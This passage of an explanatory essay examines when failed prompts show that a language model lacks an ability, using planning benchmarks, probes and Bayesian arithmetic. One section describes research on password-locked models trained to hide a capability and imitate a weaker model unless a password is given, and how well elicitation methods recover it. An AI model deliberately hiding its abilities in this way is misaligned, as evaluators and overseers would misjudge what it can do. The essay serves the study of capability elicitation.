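Given this result, any proof that no prompt could get this model to produce correct plans must limit the length of the computation or the help in the prompt. The result is not evidence that Gemini can plan, because the person who supplied the program would have done all the planning, and the model only looks up rules. Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that almost any language model is a universal computer before training, when its weights are random. If so, a model's universality is not evidence of what it has learned.

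### What does training teach?

A model may be able to represent a method that it never learns in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small puzzle to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In a path-star graph, several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal.

Suppose one path runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and the other 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The prompt lists the six arrows in random order and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5, but the model has to write the 5 right after the 7, before it writes the rest of the path.

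In ordinary training, the model sees the correct answer up to some point and learns to predict the next token:

| Answer so far | Next token | What the model needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | The whole chain back from the goal |
| 7, 5 | 1 | The arrow that leaves 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | The arrow that leaves 1 |

The last two rows need only a single lookup, which the model learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat" because part of the answer is already in view. After that, only the first choice can still train the model to look ahead. That choice depends on several lookups in a row, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward partly correct chains. If each of *l* lookups could be any of *c* operations, there are *cˡ* combinations to search, or 100,000 for ten operations and five lookups.

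The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the first step more or less at random. They were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a random first step, most of the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, even when it led away from the goal.

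Training on the reversed answer (8, 1, 5, 7) made the task much easier, and even models trained from scratch learned it. So the architecture could represent the backward method, and training could find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure, which persisted even with plenty of data, to the training objective. Other objectives work better. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary training failed again, but a model that also learned to predict the order of later tokens solved every test graph with five paths of length five. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the objective in a different way and reports close to 100% on all the graph shapes it covers.

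This is a better reason than fixed computation to expect trouble with planning, since the first move in a plan often depends on the last. But it applies only when the model writes its answer straight from start to goal. A prompt can ask the model to trace the path backwards first, which turns every step into a simple lookup. GPT-4 could have tried to follow such an instruction, unlike the models in the experiment, which had learned only to write paths.

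### Blocksworld as a path-star problem

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, applied the path-star idea to Blocksworld by treating the table as the starting point and each tower as a path. In one of their problems, which has 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3, with b34 directly on it and b37 at the top.

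A plan can begin by removing b37, but no single fact in the prompt connects b37 to b3. The model has to trace the tower upwards from b3 through a shuffled list of facts. After that move, it can find each next block to remove with one lookup. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan takes 22 actions, with 2 × (7 + 3) to remove those blocks and 2 more to put b3 on b16.

The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, four series of problems that grew in different ways. They also disguised three of the series as graph puzzles, in which "unstack" became "detach node" and the table became the "root". The counts below come from their appendix.

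| Series | Problems | Valid plans, blocks | Shortest plans, blocks | Valid plans, graph | Shortest plans, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of everything | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| More goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| More goal blocks, two per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | – | – |

The best results are impressive. With 104 goal blocks, Gemini found the shortest plan, which has 766 steps, and solved the graph version in 768.

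The abstract overstates the results when it says that the models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". That fits the first two series, where every successful plan was as short as possible. But Gemini failed more than half the problems in every series, and with 34 goal blocks it used 456 steps when 268 were enough. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both series with more goal blocks, while the appendix counts come to 33% and 36%. The 21% figure for shortest plans with one goal block per tower does match the appendix.

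The claim that Gemini outperformed conventional planners also needs caution. The planners had 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. In three of the four series, the goal blocks never get in each other's way, so a short program written for these puzzles could solve them all. Gemini still had to discover that it could deal with the towers one at a time, a shortcut the general-purpose planners did not use.

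On its successful plans, Gemini wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this steady rate as evidence that it works through the problem in order. That is plausible, and according to the expressive-power results, it is how a transformer can overcome its limits. But a longer plan also takes more tokens to draft, so the rate alone doesn't show how Gemini found the moves. The published summaries of its reasoning are more direct evidence, because they list the blocks above each goal block before the plan begins.

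The study doesn't contradict the path-star experiments, since Gemini could trace each tower in writing before choosing its first action. It does show that a language model can solve a puzzle with this structure if it reasons first. Gemini's failures were also erratic. In the graph version of the first series, it failed the easiest problem, which needs 22 steps, and solved the hardest, which needs 1,284. Failing one problem is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve harder ones.

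### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether a block is clear, from the numbers inside the network.

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B, on Blocksworld. Their probes could partly read where the blocks were and what the next few moves would be, though later moves were harder to read. This is some evidence that the models planned ahead. But the researchers analysed only successful plans, so the results don't show whether the same information was missing when the models failed.

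A model can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on several kinds of plans. Some of the resulting models were bad at giving legal actions higher probabilities than illegal ones, yet a probe could distinguish the two from the models' internal activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for a much simpler task, choosing between "a" and "an" before writing a word such as "accountant". Only Qwen-3 models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently, but the smaller ones had internal features that favoured the right answer.

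A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information detected. To test whether it does, researchers replace part of the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about a later word can be easy to detect without driving what the model writes.

Probes can weaken the claim that a model lacks some knowledge, by finding knowledge that doesn't show in its answers, but a failed probe can't establish that claim. The information may be in a form the probe can't read or in a part of the network nobody checked. Another prompt may also produce different internal activity. Outside researchers can't run these tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI has kept its weights private.

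Finding out what a model does instead of planning would better support the claim that it cannot plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this without looking inside their models, by supplying a wrong first step and watching the models follow it. They identified the shortcut that caused the models to fail on new graphs. Nobody has traced GPT-4's Blocksworld failures to a cause as precisely.

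## When do failed attempts become evidence that an ability is absent?

Failed attempts are good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same attempts would probably have succeeded on a model that has it. Adding more attempts may not strengthen the evidence much, because they may all leave out the same thing. In ordinary Blocksworld, for example, GPT-4 scored about 35% with each of the early English prompts, but 82% with a later prompt of a different kind.

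### What 600 failures can show

When the prompt included no solved example, GPT-4 solved none of the 600 Mystery problems written with random strings. If a model solves a fraction *p* of such problems, its chance of failing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 600 problems, this chance is below 5% if *p* is above 0.5%, so the result gives 95% confidence that GPT-4's success rate with that prompt is below 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures with no successes put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/*n*.

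This limit applies only to the prompt that was tested. When Valmeekam and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, GPT-4 solved 12 of the 600 problems, or 2%, which is four times the limit. The statistics were sound, but because they came from a sample of problems, they could only predict how GPT-4 would do on more problems with the same prompt. Testing more problems would not have shown how it would do with a different prompt.

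A model can also fail repeatedly at a problem it is able to solve occasionally. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 made 25 attempts at each of 100 deceptive Mystery problems and never solved 86 of them. For any one problem, 25 failures rule out only success rates above about 11%. If GPT-4 solved a problem in one of every 20 attempts on average, it would still have a 28% chance of failing all 25.

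### Ten failed methods

Drawing a conclusion about untried prompts requires an estimate of how likely each method was to find a working prompt if one existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the answer. Let *w* be the probability, before any testing, that some feasible prompt works, meaning one that a skilled team could realistically find. Let *d* be the chance that a given method would find it. After *n* independent methods have failed, the probability that a working prompt exists is

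*w*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*w*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *w*)].

The numerator is the probability that a working prompt exists but every method misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no working prompt exists, in which case every method must fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists, and that each of ten methods has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. The chance that all ten miss it is then 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence against a working prompt, lowering the probability that one exists from 50% to about 3%.

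That calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that they all share the same limitation, so that none of them could find the prompt even if it exists. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.028, or about 42%, and the final probability is 29%.

| Failed methods | Working prompt exists, if methods are independent | Working prompt exists, with a 40% chance of a shared blind spot |
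|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 45% |
| 3 | 26% | 38% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 28.6% |

More attempts of the same kind will never bring the last column below 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%, but a different kind of attempt can. Suppose an eleventh method has a 30% chance of finding the prompt even if the others share a blind spot. If it fails too, the probability drops from 29% to 23%, a much larger change than ten more methods of the old kind would make.

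The starting probability also matters. With the same 40% blind spot, someone who began 90% sure that a working prompt existed would still be 79% sure after ten failures, while someone who began at 5% would end at 2%. Both would have updated correctly. This may partly explain why the planning failures persuaded so few people to change sides. Kambhampati had a theoretical argument for expecting failure, and people who had seen earlier "never" claims proved wrong had reason to expect that a better prompt would work.

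Nobody has measured these probabilities for planning, and the percentages would change with different inputs. Whatever the inputs, though, the chance of a shared blind spot sets a minimum that more attempts can't lower.

### The blind spot in the planning tests

The early PlanBench prompts for ordinary Blocksworld all lacked the several explained solutions that AoT+ later supplied, so another prompt without them would probably have failed too. Self-critique also looked weak until Bohnet and colleagues told other models to check every precondition.

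GPT-4's negative result on Mystery Blocksworld still stands, and the attempts were more varied than those on ordinary Blocksworld. Researchers gave it the key to the disguise, returned the validator's error reports and sampled repeatedly, and each method addresses a different possible cause of failure. But like the earlier tests on ordinary Blocksworld, none of the published attempts gave GPT-4 several explained solutions or detailed instructions for checking a plan, the additions that later worked in ordinary Blocksworld.

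Later prompts also raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the disguised problems, so treating GPT-4's failures as ten independent ones would be a mistake. These gains make a moderate improvement for GPT-4 quite likely, but give much less reason to expect a prompt that makes it reliable.

### What does "able" mean?

Whether a model lacks an ability also depends on what an ability is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old idea from philosophy, that a person who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. On their account, a model is able to do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling settings. The model lacks the ability only if no such conditions exist, so a single prompt that works reliably can refute a claim that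 the ability is absent.

The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any valid plan, but nobody would say that it can plan. The reliability required depends on the purpose. GPT-4 solved 14 of 100 problems when given 25 attempts at each, which doesn't amount to an ability to plan in any ordinary sense. But if the task were designing a weapon, one success in 25 attempts might be alarming.

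Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if its answer changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details of the wording change. This definition doesn't assume that the model has intentions. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the model isn't adding.

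Evaluators can use this test to set aside answers that were not attempts at the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly made no attempt when it refused the disguised problems. GPT-3.5 often replied that a disguised problem had no solution, and this might not count as an attempt either if it would have given the same reply whatever the goal. But evaluators could end up excusing almost any failure this way. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of the problems, since a few successes among many discarded answers are poor evidence of an ability.

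Harding and Sharadin's test also exposes a disagreement in the argument about Mystery Blocksworld, over whether renaming the actions is an irrelevant change of wording. If it is, GPT-4 fails the test even in ordinary Blocksworld, because the new names ruin its plans, and its earlier successes look coincidental, much as Kambhampati says. But Harding and Sharadin count only changes that the model could encounter in the setting of interest. For example, they would not translate the questions into another language to test a model that will be used in only one. By that rule, GPT-4 could have a real but narrow ability to plan in familiar English and lack the ability to plan from arbitrary symbols. A claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore name the setting as well as the task.

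Cognitive scientists have long faced this problem because they study animals and infants, who can't explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends removing obstacles to performance before concluding that a competence is missing. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When watching puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

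Sometimes a failure remains after researchers remove an obstacle that could explain it. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim grew up in a human household and learned some signs and short phrases, but never mastered the grammar. Firestone writes that this failure makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

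GPT-4's failures when given the key to the disguise are similar to Nim's but less informative, because Nim was taught for a long time, while GPT-4 was given only one published version of the key.

Test material can also be an obstacle when it suits one kind of subject better than another. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy falls abruptly when the piece gets slightly smaller. The accuracy of image-recognition networks seemed to fall gradually, so researchers inferred that the networks recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. However, the pieces had been selected using people's responses. When another group selected pieces using the networks' responses, the networks' accuracy also fell abruptly. On PlanBench, Gemini did better with problems in PDDL and GPT-4 did better with problems in English, so using a single prompt format can create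 a similarly misleading difference between models.

Firestone's examples also show the danger of generalizing from particular trained models to a whole class of models. Many image networks labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, which suggested that such networks relied on texture and could not use shape. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture did not help identify the object, and these networks used shape. The earlier networks had relied on texture, but their design did not require it. GPT-4's failures and R1's later success on PlanBench are compatible for the same reason.

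*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers often define competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity. Harding and Sharadin instead define an ability by how a model would perform. Someone who adopts the internal definition should give more weight to studies of a model's internal activity. Harding and Sharadin also accept such evidence, because behaviour alone may not show what an answer was aimed at.

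### How much help is too much?

If any prompt is allowed, it could simply contain the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, if the question is whether a model can translate French words, a reasonable prompt could ask it to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

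Planning prompts range from one extreme to the other. The table shows what different kinds of help leave for the model to do.

| Help given | What the model still has to do | What a success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules and room to write | Find a strategy, choose the moves and track the state | The model can plan from stated rules |
| A key to disguised words | All the planning | The model can plan once it knows what the words mean |
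| Instructions for checking preconditions | Find a strategy, choose the moves and apply the checks | The model can plan if reminded how to check its work |
| A strategy for every Blocksworld problem | Apply the strategy and track the state | The model can carry out a strategy for this puzzle |
| Error reports from a validator | Propose and repair plans | The model and the validator can plan together |
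| Training on many solved problems | Solve new problems after the training | The newly trained model can plan |
| A complete planning program, one rule lookup at a time | Find the matching rule | The model can follow rules |

This table has no sharp line between revealing an ability and supplying one. Harding and Sharadin's test can expose a prompt that gives the model particular answers, because those answers stop being right when the problem changes. A prompt that supplies a dictionary is harder to detect, because the model's answers would change correctly with each French word. The tester would have to think of altering the dictionary to find out where the answers came from.

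A practical check is to try the same help on a different kind of puzzle, as Bohnet and colleagues did with self-critique. Advice to put every block on the table would fail because it is useless in a puzzle about delivering packages.

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they still count its success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, provided the fine-tuning was tiny compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed could measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

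### Testing the methods on a known ability

Before trusting a negative medical test, a laboratory runs a positive control, which checks that the test comes back positive on a sample known to contain the disease. Researchers can check elicitation methods in the same way by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" language models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. Because they could use the password to see a model's full ability, they could measure how much of it each method had missed. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

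| Method, without the password | How much of the hidden ability it recovered |
|---|---|
| Training on good solutions to coding and maths problems | Most of it, often after a single example |
| Training on correct multiple-choice answers | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Training on reference explanations of faulty code | Only part of it |
| Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Often far from all of it, however many examples |
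| Reinforcement learning from fairly good first answers | Most of it, for code and explanations of faults |
| Reinforcement learning from very poor first answers | Much less, and sometimes nothing |

The miss rate therefore ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the method and the quality of its training material. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the models could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the training answers came from the strong version of the model itself, the method recovered nearly everything in all four tasks.

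GPT-3's 20% score in Blocksworld after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it had no latent planning ability, because finished plans may have been hard for it to learn from without the reasoning behind them.

The experiment also suggests a way to tell a hidden ability from a newly taught one. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, and models whose coding and maths abilities were both locked improved at both after seeing examples of only one. If GPT-4 had a general planning ability that the disguise suppressed, a few solved examples of disguised Logistics might also improve its performance on disguised Blocksworld. If it improved only on disguised Logistics, that would look more like ordinary learning.

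Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that password-locking is an artificial way to hide an ability. A password works like a simple switch, whereas a natural ability might depend on the prompt in more complicated ways. When they built the lock into small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They made no special effort to stop clever prompts from getting around the lock, so these models can't be used to estimate how often prompting misses an ability.

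Later planning work showed that five standard models could do much better in ordinary Blocksworld than their first scores suggested. The studies weren't designed as a control for prompts, but comparing the two sets of scores shows how much of the models' ability the basic prompts had failed to bring out.

| Model | Better of two basic prompts | Best later prompt | Share the basic prompts recovered |
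|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 82% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 90% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 89% | 27% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 63% | 77% | 82% |

The models' scores with basic prompts were between about a fifth and three quarters lower than their scores with later prompts. The true gap could be larger, since even better prompts may exist. It could also be smaller if the AoT+ scores depend on the strategy in the prompt, but that doubt doesn't apply to the self-critique scores for Claude and Gemini. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it works, so the gains for these five models may be larger than is typical.

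No planning study seems to have run a deliberate positive control on disguised problems. Researchers could train an open model to solve Mystery Blocksworld only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, then have a team that doesn't know the phrase try the usual prompts. If the model scored near zero with those prompts, GPT-4's low scores with them would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An easier control would be to run the 2023 prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can solve at least 38% of disguised problems, using invented words that don't trigger its safety filter.

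### Who searches, and under what rules?

Teams searching separately for a working prompt are less likely to all miss the same one, and teams that want to succeed are likely to search further. The early results on GPT-4 would be more convincing if a team hoping to prove Kambhampati's laboratory wrong had also failed. A prize for a prompt that solves most of a new set of disguised problems would be an easy way to recruit such teams.

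People who test models for dangerous abilities have a similar incentive, because missing one could lead to a harmful release. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes its approach. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into the material they use to develop prompts. They look for and fix glaring failures, and report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat work.

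The protocol also requires researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They can't try every one, but they must show that they tried the obvious ones. The AI Security Institute admits that elicitation is partly a craft and that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A positive control on Gemini would therefore be only a rough guide to how well the same prompts work on GPT-4.

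Researchers can make a negative result more credible by fixing the limits of the search before it starts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for doing this in AI evaluations generally through pre-registration, which means publishing a study's plan before running it. For a planning test, the plan could specify the model version, the methods, the budget and the score that would count as success. These limits prevent sceptics from stopping after a few convenient failures and optimists from repeatedly extending the search.

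The final test also needs problems that played no part in choosing the prompt. If each of 1,000 prompts has a true success rate of 5%, and a program tries them all on the same 20 problems, two or three should solve at least five by luck, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. Testing those prompts on a second set of problems would show that the rate was inflated. Without that step, a large automated search would replace false negatives with false positives.

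In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) call for work on language models to adopt the standards that the planning field has developed over more than sixty years. In the 2026 version, Katz and colleagues advise researchers to generate fresh problems, check plans with a sound validator and report the full budget, including every retry and model call. They are mostly concerned with exaggerated claims of success, but a claim of failure needs the same information, because without the budget a reader can't tell whether a team tried six prompts or 6,000.

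They also warn against scores that mix skills such as reading the problem, planning and formatting the answer, and recommend reporting each stage separately. The test that included the key to the disguise would have been far more useful if its results had been separated this way.

Katz and colleagues are more doubtful about disguised problems than the early researchers were. They write that the strange names may introduce ambiguity, which may make such domains unsuitable for "reliably evaluating the performance of language models". One of them, Sarath Sreedharan, also co-wrote the 2023 study that reported GPT-4's collapse on Mystery Blocksworld.

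Their guidelines limit the conclusions that Blocksworld results can support. The table-first method solves every Blocksworld problem without search, so neither success nor failure there provides much evidence about planning in domains that require search. A broad claim about planning therefore needs tests in a variety of domains.

### What if the search never ends?

Even a search that met all these standards would leave prompts untried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no search could test a noticeable fraction of them. So a defender of the model can always respond to a failure by saying that the right prompt hasn't been tried yet. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that their own definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability.

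Failed attempts can't prove that no prompt would work, because there are always untried prompts. But someone who keeps claiming that some prompt would work, without saying what result would change their mind, is no longer making a prediction. A Bayesian calculation at least requires them to say how likely each new method is to succeed. If they gave a well-designed method a good chance and it failed, they should become less confident that any prompt would work, even though an untried one still might.

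A negative claim is more useful when it includes the effort behind it. An invented example is "Three independent teams each spent $100,000 and three months on this version of the model, and none found a prompt that solved more than 10% of fresh problems." That statement stays true even if a fourth team succeeds a year later. A company can use it to judge what to expect from a similar effort, and the fourth team can use it to avoid repeating the same methods.

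How hard evaluators should try before concluding that a model lacks an ability depends on who will use the model. Greenblatt and colleagues describe an ability as hidden from a particular party, such as a developer or an auditor, who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general abilities from what it can do in one deployment, where users may control only the prompt. The AI Security Institute considers how much skill, knowledge and computing power different malicious users would have.

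A company choosing a planning tool can treat an ability as absent if experts need six months to find a prompt that elicits it. The same assumption is dangerous in a safety decision, because a prompt has to be found only once. Sel and colleagues printed their Blocksworld prompt, for example, and anyone can now copy it in seconds. When people can share prompts freely, a claim that an ability is absent should take into account how much effort the most capable team likely to look for a prompt would make, and it needs revising as methods improve.

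Stating how much effort went into the prompt search also makes a dispute about what is possible testable by further work. Sceptics and optimists can each predict whether ten times the budget will bring a real improvement. The early planning papers don't give enough information about the search to set up that comparison properly.
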